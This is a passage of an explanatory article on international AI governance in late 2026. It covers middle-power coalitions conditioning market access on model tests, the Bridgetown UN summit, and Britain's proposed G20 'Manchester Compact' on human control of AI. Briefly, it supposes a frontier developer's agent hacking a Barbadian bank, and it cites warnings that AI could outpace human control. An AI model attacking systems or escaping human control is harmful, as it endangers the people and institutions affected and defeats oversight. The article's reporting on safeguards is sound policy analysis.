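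The coalition could instead insist that a model pass its tests before the model's developer releases it anywhere. The developer would then have to choose between losing $10 billion once and losing the coalition's market, which is worth $10 billion a year for the new model alone, plus its existing sales there. It would probably give in, unless it feared that a rival would ignore the coalition and take its customers in the rest of the world. But the American government would object much more strongly to a rule that delayed releases in Texas than to one that delayed them in Spain.

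Even the stricter rule would not be a pause, because companies use their models internally before releasing them. While waiting for test results, a developer could use the new model to help build its successor. To cover that work, the coalition would have to make market access depend on what companies do inside their laboratories, and have inspectors check. LaForge and Orr also want middle powers to set clear red lines for frontier development. These would be closer to a pause, but checking compliance from Brussels or New Delhi would be harder than testing a finished product.

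Leicht's objection to the EU's AI Act applies here too, since Washington might retaliate and members might back down. A larger coalition would help with that but would be harder to form. Of the five non-EU countries LaForge and Orr name, only South Africa endorsed the September Call at the start. Japan signed the Paris declaration later.

Macron has since taken up part of the idea. In a video message on 23 November, he argued that companies should have to agree to the Paris principles before they get access to markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This condition would be much easier to meet than LaForge and Orr's tests, because a company would only have to sign. It would still be awkward to enforce, because if Google kept refusing, France would have to threaten to block the AI in products that much of its population uses every day.

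### Bridgetown, Manchester and Geneva

Macron was speaking to a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, which the United Nations and Barbados co-hosted. The summit gave more attention to countries with very little leverage. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them. She agreed, when asked, that a frontier developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" for a developer's models in an emergency. The switch would give her some control over the use of AI at home by cutting off access in Barbados, but it could not stop an agent attacking from a server abroad.

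Such countries are also the least able to cope with an attack. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Many countries have also hardly been consulted. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at a UN dialogue on AI governance in July had never before taken part in any discussion of AI.

The hosts had not planned a negotiated outcome. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres asked member states to develop his risk management framework within a year, and that Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. Participants also proposed that countries in a region share pools of AI chips. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports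 that Guterres wants about $3 billion to start a fund for AI skills and infrastructure, but that the final appeal contained no firm funding. It also reports no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so his successor will do most of the work on his framework.

Britain has a better opportunity in 2027, when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, India and Brazil. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told members of parliament that he wanted the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his four "guardrails". Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks.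 The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands.

Burnham relied on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which believes, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. It also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports. Campaigners for a pause could cite that statement, since it seems natural to ask developers not to build the next generation of models yet if nobody can show that the methods will work on them. Burnham called instead for transparency and human control, which may be as much as he thinks the G20 could accept.

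Burnham can offer more than a place to meet. He has offered other countries the expertise of the British institute, which will publish details of proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami. The institute's annual budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million its American counterpart receives, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Britain can also get the companies to attend. On 4 December, representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the London launch of ten principles on AI that grew out of meetings convened by King Charles, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). At the launch, Demis Hassabis said that "we need to give ourselves the time and space to get the science right".

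Unlike the September Call, the G20 compact would normally need consensus among the group's members. President Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, could therefore block it or water it down. The G20 also leaves out many of the most active countries. Norway, Finland, the Netherlands, Singapore and Kenya endorsed the Call at the start, but none is a full member.

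The timing is also a problem. The Manchester summit is on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. That is more than 14 months after Amodei gave a warning about the next 6 to 12 months. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for the summit and said international work should start at once. Geneva will host the next global AI summit in June 2027, and LaForge and Orr want middle powers to arrive there with a common safety agenda and red lines. As of early December 2026, middle powers had two overlapping lists of signatories, some promises from companies and a British plan for standards, but no agreement on what should happen when a developer crosses a red line.
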